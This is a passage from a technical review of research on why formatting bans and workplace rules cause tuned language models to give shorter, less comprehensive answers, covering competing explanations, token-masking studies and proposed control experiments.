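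Qwen's short answers had a higher perplexity than its long rewrites (5.6 against 5.1), so the authors argue that the model was not simply following the most probable path. They call this the strongest single piece of evidence against improbable wording as the explanation, and they state it as a general finding. However, Mistral's short answers had a lower perplexity than its rewrites (2.2 against 2.8), which contradicts that generalization.

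The comparison also favours long texts. The branching-factor experiments found that a model's predictions are usually least certain near the beginning of an answer, and the beginning makes up most of a 55-word answer. A long rewrite with numbered steps and regular headings has many easily predicted tokens that lower its average. Comparing only the first 50 tokens of each answer would be fairer.

### Four explanations of minimal mode

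The term "planning failure" places the fault between what the model can write and what it does write. It doesn't explain why a rule about commas leads to a short answer, for which there are at least four possible reasons.

The paper attributes the loss to template dependence. If this is right, the loss should depend on how much of the usual answer the ban rules out.

A model may also treat a ban as a request for brevity. People who ask for a concise answer often add other rules about style, so a model could learn to respond to any such rule with a short, plain reply. It could still use the format, but would act as if the user didn't want it. If so, the loss should depend on how the instruction is worded, and a ban on something irrelevant should also shorten the answer.

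Developers train models to follow checkable rules, including bans like these, and those training examples could also be the cause. *SEIF* (2026), a method for improving instruction following, lists 24 types of constraint, including "No commas" and "Forbidden words". If the example answers for such requests were short, the model would have learned to give short answers when a request contains a ban.

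Suppose each sentence in an answer has a 5% chance of containing a forbidden comma. A four-sentence answer then passes an automatic check 81% of the time, and a 30-sentence answer only 21% of the time. A developer who keeps only the answers that pass will keep mostly short ones, without asking for brevity. These numbers are invented, but the bias exists whenever each extra sentence adds a chance of failure and nothing rewards thoroughness.

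Finally, obeying the ban may use capacity that the model would otherwise use for content, since it has to avoid the banned item at every step while working out what to write next. If so, the loss should be larger when bans are harder to obey or more numerous.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they may apply to different models. They do make different predictions:

| Test | Blocked template | Ban treated as a request for brevity | Short answers in training | Effort spent on compliance |
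|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a word the answer would never contain | No loss | Loss | Loss, if the training data had similar bans | Little loss |
| Comma ban with a request for a full-length answer | Loss remains | Loss mostly disappears | Loss shrinks | Loss remains |
| Decoder-level block on commas, prompt unchanged | Loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Unusual kind of rule, absent from the training data | Depends on the tokens it blocks | Loss | Little loss | Depends on its difficulty |

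Blocking commas in the decoder is useful because it requires no instruction that could itself affect the answer. The program has to block every token that contains a comma, since many vocabularies have tokens that combine a comma with a quotation mark or a line break. The text may be clumsy because the model can't adjust in advance for a rule that isn't in its prompt, so the relevant measure is whether the answer still covers the topic.

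### How well the existing results fit

Some results fit the blocked-template explanation poorly. Banning semicolons causes a substantial loss even though many answers don't contain them, while banning lists causes the smallest loss. In the vaccine example, Qwen's rewrite kept the whole template without using "the", so banning that word didn't block the template.

The bullet ban's request for prose paragraphs supplies another format and also hints that the user wants a longer answer. A defender could reasonably call the ban a special case because of the format, but the brevity explanation accounts for the small loss just as well. Adding either "Write in prose" or "Write several paragraphs" to the comma ban could separate the effect of the format hint from that of the length hint.

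A study of a different restriction also suggests that the request matters more than the blocked tokens. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary chat with requests for answers in JSON, a data format for software. For the 36 models whose providers could also enforce the format during generation, answers averaged 1.79 bits of surprise in ordinary chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON, and 1.53 when the provider also enforced it. The request accounted for nearly all of the change. This is only an analogy, because the study measured the variety of answers, not their length, and never enforced the format without also asking for it.

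The evidence on effort is mixed. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. GPT-OSS-20B avoided the forbidden words in 97.4% of its descriptions with reasoning switched on and in 72.2% with it off. Avoiding words therefore seems to take some effort, at least in a game where the forbidden words are the obvious ones to use. The result doesn't show that this effort reduces the model's capacity to handle content.

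Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had already solved, derived five constraints from its own successful answer, such as including a word that the answer already contained, and gave it the problem again with those constraints added. The model had already solved the problem while satisfying every constraint, yet it often failed the second time. The table shows the share of problems it still solved.

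| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |

Some of these failures are not caused by the constraints. The researchers selected problems that the model had solved once, and a small change to the prompt can turn a lucky success into a failure. As a control, they reworded the mathematics problems to the same length as the constrained versions without adding constraints. Qwen then solved 92.7% and Llama 92.6%. This drop is more than half of the loss they measured on mathematics for both models, though they call it negligible. They report no such control for the other two subjects, where the losses were larger.

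Even so, constraints that the model could easily meet also lowered performance somewhat, which a blocked template can't explain. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model attends too much to these constraints. In seven models, the failed answers placed more attention on the constraint's tokens than the successful ones did, especially towards the end. This fits the effort explanation, but the failure could also have come first, because a model that has gone wrong in a problem may then attend more to the parts of the prompt that are still easy to satisfy. Telling the model to put the correct solution first and the constraint second made little difference. On mathematics, Qwen went from 86.5% to 86.3% and Llama from 87.2% to 90.0%.

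Adding the list ban to the comma ban reduces the loss even though it gives a model more rules to follow, which is evidence against effort as the main cause.

### The missing control

The most useful addition would be a ban on a word that the answer would never contain, such as "Do not use the word 'walrus' in your response" after a question about gradient descent. This ban would have the same form as the others, but it would not block any part of the template and would take almost no effort to obey. Qi and colleagues similarly used constraints that the model's own answer already met, but they measured whether solutions were correct, not how thorough they were.

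The test should also include a harmless sentence that isn't an instruction, because any extra text could change an answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) used one in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of whether models give in to users who disagree with them. After the user's objection, they added "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." On multiple-choice questions, this raised the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's replies from 483 characters to 517, while a request to be concise reduced it to 26. On open questions, where the user only asked whether the model was sure, the harmless sentence shortened Llama's replies by about 10%, from 915 characters to 824.

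So an extra sentence doesn't by itself produce anything like the comma result, at least in these short exchanges. The replies to the concise request also show that Llama can readily give very short answers. If a comma ban triggers a weaker form of the same behaviour, minimal mode may be a response to a perceived request for brevity rather than a fallback.

Adding even a neutral sentence to a prompt can raise accuracy. Li, Krishnan and Padman compared explicit hints about the unstated requirement with neutral sentences of the same length. The hint raised Llama 4's accuracy by 29 percentage points more than the neutral sentence did. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was only 2 points, so almost all of the hint's apparent benefit came from adding a sentence of any kind.

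A reasonable version of the full test would give each question in seven forms:

- the question alone;
- with a harmless sentence;
- with a harmless instruction, such as a request for British spelling;
- with a ban on an absent word;
- with the comma ban;
- with the comma ban and a request for a full-length answer;
- alone, with a decoder-level block on commas.

The absent word must be one the model would not normally use in its answers, so the tester can sample 20 unconstrained answers to each question and choose a common, neutral word that appears in none of them. Using several words is better than using one, because a strange word might draw attention. Apart from the banned word, the instruction should match the comma ban exactly.

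This test doesn't need many answers. If repeated answers to the same question vary in length by about 20%, and the ban affects all questions similarly, three answers to each form of 40 questions would measure the average change in length to within about five percentage points. If banning an absent word shortened answers as much as banning semicolons did, the effect would be obvious.

The result would also show how much of the loss comes from the instruction itself. Suppose banning commas lowers comprehensiveness by 30% and banning an absent word lowers it by 25%. Then most of the loss comes from the instruction, and at most a small part comes from having to do without commas. If banning the absent word didn't lower comprehensiveness, the blocked-template explanation would look much stronger, although effort could still account for the loss.

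Testing with an absent-word ban doesn't show whether the model learned to treat bans in general as requests for brevity or picked up the habit from particular training examples. Finding out would require looking at the examples, and there appear to be no published figures on the length of the answers in training sets for constraint following. Olmo 3 would be a good place to start because its developers publish their training data and its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model lost 37.7% of its comprehensiveness under the eight bans. A researcher could collect the requests that forbid a word or punctuation mark, match them with similar requests that don't, and compare the lengths of the answers. If the answers to the constrained requests were just as long, short training answers would be an unlikely explanation for that model's loss.

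## Whether instruction tuning is the cause

If a ban hurts a tuned model's answers but not those of its base version, something in instruction tuning must be responsible. Tuned models have looked more fragile than base models when researchers asked both to avoid something, but mostly more robust when researchers blocked tokens during generation.

### Asking base models to follow the same bans

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the base versions of three of the models in their study on the same 40 questions and eight bans, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

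| Model | Comprehensiveness change, base | Comprehensiveness change, tuned | Baseline win rate, base | Baseline win rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% | 45% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% | 59% | 78.1% |

They conclude that the bans do not systematically harm base models, and that training after pretraining accounts for all of Qwen's 55-point swing. The contrast between base and tuned versions is very strong for Qwen but weak for Mistral, whose base version lost almost two thirds as much as its tuned version. The base Mistral also scored lower under seven of the eight bans, so the harm looks fairly systematic.

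The results for each ban make the picture less tidy.

| Banned item | Qwen base | Llama base | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | −2% | −18% | −8% |
| Colon | +4% | −9% | −11% |
| Semicolon | +7% | −20% | −10% |
| The word "the" | +5% | −23% | −24% |
| Five linking words | −6% | −3% | +1% |
| Bullet points and lists | +16% | +12% | −6% |
| Comma and colon | +6% | −14% | −15% |
| Comma, bullet points and lists | +28% | +17% | −16% |

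When the prompt banned the word "the", the tuned Llama and Mistral lost 24% and 20% on average, and their base versions lost about as much. Based on these averages, instruction tuning can hardly be the main reason the ban hurts the tuned models.

The four largest gains all came under the two bans that include the sentence "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." The paper suggests that a ban can force a base model's repetitive, unstructured output into more focused prose. The extra sentence may matter more than the ban, because asking for prose paragraphs makes an essay a more likely continuation. Under the other six bans, the base Llama loses about 15% on average, up from 8% under all eight, while the tuned version loses 27%. The base Mistral loses 11% and the tuned one 21%. Qwen's base version still gains about 2%, while its tuned version loses 53%.

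The win rates also exaggerate the contrast between the base and tuned models. Under the ban on "the", the base Llama lost 1.48 points on the ten-point scale, and its unconstrained answer won 65% of the pairs. The tuned version lost 2.16 points, and its unconstrained answer won 98%. If the score differences within pairs are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 3.8 points for the base model and 1.1 for the tuned one. If the base model's differences varied as little as the tuned model's, its loss of 1.48 points would give a win rate of about 91%. A base model's win rate can therefore be close to chance even if the ban hurts its answers, because their quality varies so much.

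The same scatter makes the base averages uncertain. With a standard deviation of 3.8 points, an average over 40 pairs could easily be off by 1.2 points, about 18% of the base Llama's score. No single figure in the base table is strong evidence, not even the two large losses under the ban on "the".

### Why a base model might seem unaffected

The paper reports compliance only for the tuned Llama and Qwen, so it is unclear whether the base models followed the bans. If a base model lost 40% of its comprehensiveness whenever it avoided commas, but avoided them in only a fifth of its answers, its average loss would be 8%, the same as the base Llama's.

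Counting the commas in the base models' answers would show how serious this problem is. Judging only compliant answers would not solve it, because this would favour short answers, just as filtering training examples for compliance would.

The paper also doesn't describe the prompt format used for the base models. A bare question followed by "Do not use any commas in your response" resembles an exam, so a base model might continue it with more instructions or another question. Two or three worked examples before each question would make an answer more likely.

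Another difficulty is that the base models' unconstrained answers already omitted most of the detail, so a constraint couldn't remove much more. Those answers scored between 5.8 and 6.4, compared with 8.3 to 9.0 for the tuned models.

The tuned Llama and Mistral scored higher with a ban (averaging 6.59 and 6.84) than their base versions did without one (6.36 and 6.01). For Qwen, the tuned version fell to 4.66 under the bans and the base version scored 6.23. These scores are not fully comparable, because a pairwise rating depends on the other answer in the pair, and the judge saw Qwen's short answers beside very full ones. If they were comparable, they would show that tuning made Qwen worse at answering under a ban but made Llama and Mistral better at it, while raising their unconstrained scores enough to leave room for a larger drop. Judging the constrained answers of the base and tuned versions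 directly against each other would settle whether tuning had these effects.

Even a clear difference between a tuned model and its base version would show only that something in instruction tuning causes the loss. A tuned model that had learned to treat bans as requests for brevity would also differ from its base version.

### Blocking the model's first choice of word

A decoder-level block avoids the compliance problem because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) use one in *Decoding-Level Taboo* to test whether models can still complete a task when they can't produce their preferred continuation. They argue that a ban in the prompt can't test this cleanly, because a model might fail by misinterpreting the rule or not following it.

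Their program leaves the prompt alone and repeats these steps as the model writes:

1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program checks whether the highest-scoring token would start a new word. If so, it sets the logits of the top i tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero.
3. The program picks the highest-scoring token that remains.
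4. If the chosen word has more than one token, the model completes it without interference.

The researchers used values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for i. At i = 1, the model must use its second choice at the start of nearly every word. Restricting the mask to word starts matters because masking inside a word mostly produces misspelled fragments. On 100 math problems, Google's tuned Gemma-3-12B solved 81% with the mask at word starts and 1% with the mask inside words.

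The same mask can disturb one model much more than another. To measure this, the researchers define the injected surprisal of each intervention as

ΔS = log₂(P(first choice) / P(chosen token))

where both probabilities come from the model before masking. If the first choice has a probability of 0.90 and the chosen token 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the injected surprisal is about 4.2 bits. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, it is only 0.4 bits, because the model was almost as willing to use the second word. Tuned models are usually more certain of the next token, as their lower branching factors indicate, so we would expect the mask to push them further. It did so for the tuned Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, but not for Llama.

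The main result is the conditional retention, the share of problems solved without the mask that the model also solves with it:

R = (problems solved both with and without the mask) / (problems solved without the mask)

A model that normally solves 400 problems and still solves 200 of them under the mask has a retention of 50%. Problems that it solves only under the mask don't count.

### Tuned models often coped better

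Instruction tuning greatly raised retention in three of the four model families on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. Each version of a model answered the same 500 problems after seeing two worked examples.

| Model | Base, i = 1 | Tuned, i = 1 | Tuned, i = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

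At i = 8, every base model retained less than 8%. A less disruptive mask can't explain the tuned models' advantage, because the tuned versions had higher injected surprisal in the three families where tuning helped.

The measure tests each version on the problems it normally solves, so the versions are compared on different problems. A tuned model that solves more problems probably has harder ones in its set, which would make its retention look too low. Comparing only the problems that both versions solve would be fairer. The tuned models may also have seen many worked mathematical solutions during instruction tuning. If so, some of their advantage comes from practice at this kind of problem and may not extend to other tasks.

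Larger models were generally more robust, but size alone doesn't ensure robustness. Within the Qwen2.5 family at i = 1, both the base and tuned versions of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, retained 6%. At 32 billion parameters, the base version retained 59% and the tuned version 93%, but at 72 billion these figures fell to 39% and 85%.

Kamijo and colleagues write that the gap between base and tuned models widens with size. At i = 1, it grows from zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 40 points at 7 billion, but is 34 points at 32 billion and 46 at 72 billion. The largest models were tested on only 100 problems, so these differences may be due to chance. The widening is clearer under the stronger mask, i = 8, where the tuned 32-billion-parameter model retained 74% and its base version 13%, a much larger gap than at 7 billion.

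Llama's base version also had no advantage over the tuned version at a larger size. Under the mask, Llama-3.1-70B kept 36% of its normal accuracy in the base version and 75% in the tuned version. These figures come from a single run on 100 problems and use a slightly different measure from conditional retention.

The advantage did not extend to every task. On TriviaQA, where the answers are single facts, the base and tuned versions performed similarly in every family. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the mask often blocks the letter of the chosen answer, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. On HumanEval, where the task is to write short Python programs, nearly every model's retention was zero. Python keywords such as "return" have no synonyms that a model could use instead.

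### The failures were loops rather than short answers

The researchers examined 64 problems that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B normally solved but failed at i = 1. It sometimes gave a wrong final number, but more often it never reached an answer. In a problem about how long a cat and a dog take to eat, it kept repeating the same divisions until it ran out of tokens. In another, it listed ever longer ways of writing 216 as a sum. Doubling the token limit to 1,024 didn't help.

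Masking preferred tokens made the solutions longer, whereas answers in minimal mode are short and plain. At i = 1, the masked solutions were on average about 1.4 times as long as usual. By i = 8, the tuned OLMo and Gemma models wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as usual. If losing preferred tokens were enough to cause minimal mode, we would expect at least some of these solutions to shrink. The worked examples may have prevented that by showing the model how full a solution should be, and avoiding the obvious word often takes more words. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any disruption of a tuned model's usual path leads to a minimal answer.

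### Why the two results can both be right

The masking results fit poorly with a broad version of template dependence, in which tuned models perform well only on their usual path. A narrower version could still be true, because the two experiments differ in intervention, task and measure.

A comma ban is stated in advance and forbids the same character throughout. The mask is applied without warning, and its target changes with every word, so a word blocked in one sentence may be available in the next. The mask also leaves most of the usual format alone. Commas, colons and line breaks don't normally start a new word, so the mask doesn't act when one of them is the model's first choice. It can also miss the first token of an answer, numerals, and words attached to punctuation. The tokens that matter most to headings and lists are therefore among those it is least likely to block.

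The tasks also differ. When asked about encryption, the model has to decide how much to cover, whereas a GSM8K problem has one correct number and its prompt already contains two example solutions. As in Jehu-Appiah's study, a brief answer with the right result is not scored lower for covering less.

Mathematics alone cannot explain the difference, because a model can evidently be fragile on one test of mathematics and robust on the other. On the mathematical questions in MT-Bench, prompt-level bans halved the comprehensiveness of Qwen's answers but didn't hurt Llama's. Under the mask on GSM8K, the tuned Qwen did much better than the tuned Llama.

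### Asking and blocking in the same game

The Taboo-game study, *Don't Say It!*, comes closer to a direct comparison because it tries both methods on the same task. Its models described the words on 194 Italian game cards in at most 30 words each. In one condition, the prompt listed the forbidden words. In another, the program blocked them during generation, either by masking related tokens in advance or by letting the model complete a forbidden word, then returning to that word's first token and choosing again. A third condition suppressed internal model features that the researchers had linked to the forbidden words.

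People guessed the target word in 24 of 63 attempts (38.10%) when the descriptions were written under blocking, 9 of 29 (31.03%) when they were written with features suppressed, and 15 of 64 (23.44%) when they were written under a prompt-level ban. A gap as large as the one between blocking and the prompt-level ban would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the human result is only suggestive.

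Results from two model judges agreed with it for Gemma-3-4B, a small tuned model. The table shows how often the start of the target word was among the judge's ten most probable predictions.

| Condition for Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Blocking in advance | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Blocking with backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |

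Both methods made the descriptions harder to guess, but the ban in the prompt had the larger effect. The paper suggests that an instructed model becomes overly cautious and gives little information, while a blocked model has to find a precise paraphrase. This would support the view that the instruction itself makes answers less informative.

Some descriptions included the target word, which makes guessing trivial. For Gemma, 1.5% did so both under the prompt-level ban and when the program blocked tokens in advance, so this can't explain the difference between those two conditions. It is a bigger problem for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, which included the word in 17.5% of its blocked descriptions and 3.1% of its prompted ones. The result for that model also depended on the judge, since its blocked descriptions were easier to guess when Gemma was the judge and slightly harder when GPT-OSS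 was.

The paper doesn't say whether the prompt also listed the forbidden words in the blocking condition. If it did, the study compares an instruction alone with an instruction plus a block, and the advantage of blocking must have some other cause. Because of the 30-word limit, the study also can't show whether either method shortens a long answer. The study included no base models, so it can't connect the effect to instruction tuning.

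Blocking also caused problems. One card's forbidden phrase included the Italian words for "for" and "the", so blocking in advance removed 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated to the phrase. About 6% of the descriptions generated with blocking and shown to people switched into another language. In one case, the model described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid.

### Blocking thousands of favourite phrases

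How much a block lowers quality depends heavily on how precise it is. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the phrases that tuned models overuse in fiction. They found these phrases by comparing 2,000 stories from each model with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in Gemma-3-12B's stories as in human text.

The simplest method, token banning, gives the first token of each unwanted word or phrase a very low score. This also blocks harmless words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" blocks every word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, Gemma's writing quality, as scored by GPT-5, fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors. The paper calls token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

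Their alternative waits until a complete unwanted phrase appears, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. It removed all 8,000 patterns, and the quality score rose slightly above the normal level. However, the backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the patterns on its own. Their method adjusts only the tokens at the point where an unwanted phrase would begin and keeps the rest close to the original model. With 8,000 patterns, this training reduced the patterns' frequency by 83% and left writing quality at 67.5. DPO on the same examples reduced the frequency by 81% but lowered quality to 54.6.

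These results are evidence against strong dependence on stock phrases, since Gemma could write equally good stories without thousands of its usual ones. They don't extend easily to explanatory answers. The rubric includes criteria such as coherence, grammar and repetition, but none for how much a text covers. The prompt for generating training stories also included a request for 1,000 words, which would discourage short answers. The study tested only tuned models, so its results don't indicate whether their base versions would have coped better or worse.

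### The missing experiment

None of these studies blocks one chosen token on an open question while keeping the prompt unchanged. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

A related result suggests that blocking certain tokens could shorten answers without any instruction. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a method that learns a number to add to each token's score. Under a reward for shorter answers, it learned to suppress 4,023 tokens, including heading markers and words such as "Also" and "Specifically", which tend to introduce more text. But training selected these tokens because suppressing them shortens answers, and it suppressed thousands together, so we can't infer what would happen if only the comma were blocked.

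The experiment could run four conditions on the base and tuned versions of one model. Three come from the seven-form test described earlier: the question alone, the comma ban, and the decoder-level block on commas. The fourth combines the ban and the block. Both versions should get the same worked examples of full answers, so that the base model has a clear format to follow.

The fourth condition removes the compliance problem because neither version can use a comma. The block alone is the best test of dependence on the token, and its possible results are fairly easy to interpret.

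| Result when only the block applies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tuned version loses content and the base version doesn't | Instruction tuning made full answers depend on commas |
| Both versions lose a similar amount | Text without commas is hard to write, with or without tuning |
| Neither version loses much, but the tuned one does under the ban | The instruction causes the loss |

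A decoder-level block also needs a different control from a prompt-level ban. Blocking a word that the model would never use barely affects generation, so it can't show how much harm this kind of disruption normally does. A better control is to block a common word with no role in the layout, such as "of". Comparing the total injected surprisal over an answer would show whether blocking "of" disturbs the model about as much as blocking the comma. If it does, and the loss is similar, the effect isn't specific to commas.

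The block on commas should include the full-width comma used in Chinese text, because a multilingual model might otherwise switch to it. For a word such as "the", backtracking would be safer than a simple mask because it doesn't block longer words that contain it. The scorer should also count looping answers separately. A model that hasn't been told about the block may reach a point where only a comma fits and start to loop, which would lower the score even though the answer isn't minimal.

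A smaller version of the test would block only the first token of the answer, such as the asterisks that open a bold title, and let the model generate the rest normally. Changing one token should have little effect on fluency, so if the answer still lost much of its content, that would be strong evidence that the rest depends on the opening. Repeating the test on each released stage of Olmo 3 could show whether the dependence begins with SFT or with preference training.

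## What is known about deployed models

Most of the evidence comes from small, downloadable models tested under rules that hardly anyone would impose. Companies usually run larger or commercial models, and their rules concern tone, caution or the format their software needs. Researchers have tested realistic rules on small models and other restrictions on commercial models, but they have rarely tested realistic rules on commercial models.

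### Four workplace rules

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added four rules, one at a time, to their 40 questions and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs. The rules were:

- **Professional tone:** no exclamation marks, casual language or informal expressions.
- **No opener:** no greeting, acknowledgement or phrase such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", and an instruction to start "directly with the first substantive sentence of your answer".
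- **Hedged language:** no definitive claims, and words such as "may" or "evidence suggests" in place of facts stated directly.
- **Plain language:** no jargon, acronyms or complex sentences, only everyday words and short sentences.

| Rule | Comprehensiveness change, Llama | Baseline win rate, Llama | Comprehensiveness change, Qwen | Baseline win rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | 82% | −20.2% | 98% |
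| No opener | −17.6% | 92% | −40.4% | 100% |
| Hedged language | −26.4% | 95% | −26.8% | 100% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | 100% | −50.1% | 100% |
| Average | −22.5% | 92% | −34.4% | 99% |

The paper calls these losses comparable to those under the eight bans. That is fair for Llama, which lost 25.9% under the bans, but Qwen lost noticeably less here than the 48.1% it lost under the bans.

The rule about professional tone is the clearest test of the four, because a formal explanation can cover as much as an informal one. Llama lost 12.6% under this rule, less than under any of the eight bans on the same 40 questions. Qwen lost 20.2%, and its answers shrank by 148 words, or about a third, though a professional tone doesn't require shorter answers. The experiment had no harmless instruction as a control, so we can't tell how much of the loss and shortening any extra sentence would have caused.

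The paper's earlier pilot, which left out the rule about openers, averaged −24.1% for Llama and −32.4% for Qwen. The authors take the similarity to their final results as a sign of robustness, but the table's other three rows average −24.0% and −32.4%. The pilot probably supplied those rows, in which case it isn't a second measurement.

Companies usually put such rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. The authors describe a professional tone as the default system prompt for nearly every corporate deployment, but cite no evidence. They also don't report comparing a rule in the system prompt with the same rule attached to the question. The position could matter because a rule attached to one question may look like a hint about the answer the user wants this time, while a standing rule has to suit both long and short answers.

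### What happens without "Certainly!"

The result for openers is the most striking of the four. Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113, although the rule concerns only how the answer begins.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think the opener works as a trigger. In their account, the model learned in training that "Certainly!" comes before a long, structured answer, so when it can't write the opener, it doesn't produce that kind of answer. This would be template dependence in its purest form, because the first few words would control the rest of the answer.

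Models can give full answers without a conversational opener. Qwen's full answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", and Llama's usual answer about gradient descent begins with a bold title, so neither would have broken the ban on conversational phrases. If the opener were necessary, such answers should be rare. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 unconstrained answers open with a conversational phrase, and the trigger explanation can apply only to those that do.

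The instruction may matter more than the missing words. People who tell an assistant to skip the pleasantries and start with the substance are often in a hurry, and a model could reasonably treat this as a request for a short answer. Qwen's loss of 40.4% is also close to its 41.5% loss under the semicolon ban, another rule that often removes nothing from the usual answer. We would expect similar losses if both rules mainly signal that the user wants something brief and plain.

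The instruction to start with the first substantive sentence seems to rule out titles as well as pleasantries, because a bold title isn't a sentence. Judging by the two published examples, this would disrupt Llama's usual format more than Qwen's. Under the trigger explanation, we would therefore expect Llama to lose more than Qwen, but it lost less than half as much.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Many programs let the tester write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. The tester could combine this with the rule in four ways:

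| Prompt | Supplied start of the answer | If the opener is the trigger | If the rule suggests brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | "Certainly!" | Long | Long |
| Question only | A plain first sentence | Short | Long |
| Question and rule | "Certainly!" | Long | Short |
| Question and rule | A plain first sentence | Short | Short |

The second row is the most informative because it removes the opener without giving any instruction. The third is harder to interpret because an answer that already breaks the rule might lead the model to ignore the rest of the rule, including any hint of brevity. The plain sentence should come from one of the model's own short answers, because a sentence from a long answer could itself encourage more detail.

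### Rules that change the task

The hedging rule probably limits the content of an answer, although the authors say that it and the rules about tone and openers do not. Many of the test questions ask for established facts, such as how DNA replicates or how a compiler works. A model that must avoid definitive claims has to express unwarranted doubt about these facts or leave them out. A judge may also find an answer full of "might" and "could" less thorough, even when it covers the same points.

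Qwen lost far more than Llama under most of the bans, but both lost about 26% under the hedging rule. The authors conclude that both models' knowledge is tied to assertive templates. A simpler explanation for the equal losses would be that obeying the hedging rule causes a loss in any model.

For plain language, the paper treats the measured loss as an upper bound on the unintended loss, because some of it is intended. But it notes that Qwen's answers fell from 436 words to 145, which seems too large a drop to result from removing jargon. This is a good argument, because explaining an idea without its technical name usually takes more words. The request for short sentences could also have suggested a short answer.

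Asking for a full-length answer in plain language would give a better baseline. A judge could then compare two answers written for the same kind of reader, and simplification would be a less likely explanation for any remaining difference.

None of the four rules was tested with human ratings or the count of surviving claims. The results depend on one judge, and its instructions included the phrase "structured explanation".

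### The one commercial model under the bans

GPT-4o-mini was the only commercial model that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested with the bans. Its answers became 31% less comprehensive and shrank from 472 words to 216. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o chose the unconstrained answer every time under seven of the eight bans, and 92% of the time under the ban on bullet points and lists.

This shows that commercial training doesn't by itself prevent response collapse. It is weak evidence about the models companies would choose today, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better, but it is also an older model.

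### Requests for JSON and other formats

Companies routinely impose this kind of restriction because software often needs answers in a fixed format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) measured how much it reduces performance in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four closed models, which users can reach only through a provider.

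The models answered questions freely or in one of four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). In some runs, the only control on the format was an instruction in the prompt. In others, the program also blocked every token that would make the output invalid. The table gives the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with separate reasoning switched off.

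| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Format requested in the prompt | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (open) | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
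| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Every open model lost accuracy on average, but three of the four closed models lost none when the prompt merely asked for a format. Some of them did better on the logic puzzles, apparently because the format made them work through the clues in order.

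For the open models, most of the harm came from asking for the format. With the same prompt in both conditions, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that the researchers examined, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it when the format was requested but not enforced. This agrees with the evidence from word bans that an instruction can do harm even if it blocks few of the tokens the model would have used.

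About 71% of the formatted answers were also shorter than the free ones, and the median difference across all answers was 162 tokens. Answers that became much shorter or much longer were the most likely to go from right to wrong. The researchers sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so some answers would also have gone from right to wrong in a second free attempt. They don't report how many, but the average losses in the table don't depend on that number.

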